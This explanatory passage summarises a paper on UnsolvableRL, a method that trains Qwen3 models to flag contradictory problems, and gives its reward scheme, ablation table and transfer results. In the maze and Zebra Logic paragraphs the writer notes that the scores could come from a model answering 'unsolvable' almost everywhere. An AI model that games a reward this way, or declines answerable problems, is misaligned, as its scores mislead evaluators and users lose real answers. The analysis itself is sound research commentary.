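*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) tested the effect of such a penalty. Its method, UnsolvableRL, uses problems that have no solution because their conditions conflict, rather than problems with missing facts. In a maze, for example, an obstacle blocks a junction that every route to the exit passes through, so more information wouldn't help anyone find a way out.

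Some of the contradictions take a lot of work to find. One problem asks for the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 if we change any one of its digits to 1. The answer is 5694. The altered version adds that if we divide N by 1,000, the sum of the quotient and remainder must leave the same remainder as N on division by 7. But 5694 leaves a remainder of 3, while 5 + 694 = 699 leaves 6. Learning to find such conflicts may not help a model notice a missing fact.

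The model earns 1 point for solving a solvable problem or calling an unsolvable one "unsolvable", and loses 0.5 for calling a solvable one "unsolvable". It can also reply that a problem is beyond its abilities. The reward for that reply is proportional to τ − β, where β is the model's current success rate on the problem and τ is a target that rises during training, so the reply is rewarded only on problems the model usually fails. The two replies distinguish a flaw in the problem from a limit of the model, which a single "I don't know" would not.

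To find out which parts of the method mattered, Peng and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with and without unsolvable problems, and with and without the penalty. The table shows the share of solvable problems each version solved and the share of unsolvable ones it recognised.

| Training | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: recognised | 4B: solved | 4B: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 41.7% | 43.4% | 38.8% |
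| Solvable only, no penalty | 22.2% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Solvable only, with penalty | 26.5% | 4.2% | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 21.6% | 85.0% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 24.2% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 81.5% |

When the training contained only solvable problems, adding the penalty reduced the smaller model's recognition rate from 68.8% to 4.2%. Peng and colleagues call this "capability collapse", but the incentive is enough to explain the drop, even if the model lost no ability. If every training problem is solvable, the model always loses half a point for calling one "unsolvable", so it learns never to do so. When the training included both solvable and unsolvable problems, the penalty had a much smaller effect. It slightly increased the share of problems solved and reduced the share of contradictions recognised.

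Training on solvable problems without the penalty made both Qwen3 models better at recognising unsolvable ones, which doesn't fit the hallucination tax. But the same training reduced a Llama model's recognition rate from 34.6% to 4.1%, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

After longer training with the full method, Qwen3-4B solved 69.4% of the solvable problems and recognised 87.5% of the unsolvable ones. Peng and colleagues didn't report how often the models called a solvable problem "unsolvable". This missing figure matters most for the smaller model's maze results. After the full training, Qwen3-1.7B recognised 95.2% of the easy mazes that had no route but solved none of those that did, and it could have got these scores by calling nearly every maze unsolvable.

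The gains carried over only partly to two kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training. On Zebra Logic, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, Qwen3-4B's recognition of unsolvable puzzles rose from 69.0% to 87.0%. But it solved only 8.8% of the solvable puzzles, so a habit of answering "unsolvable" could account for some of the increase. On the 8-puzzle, where the solver slides numbered tiles into order, recognition rose from 0% to 15.8%.
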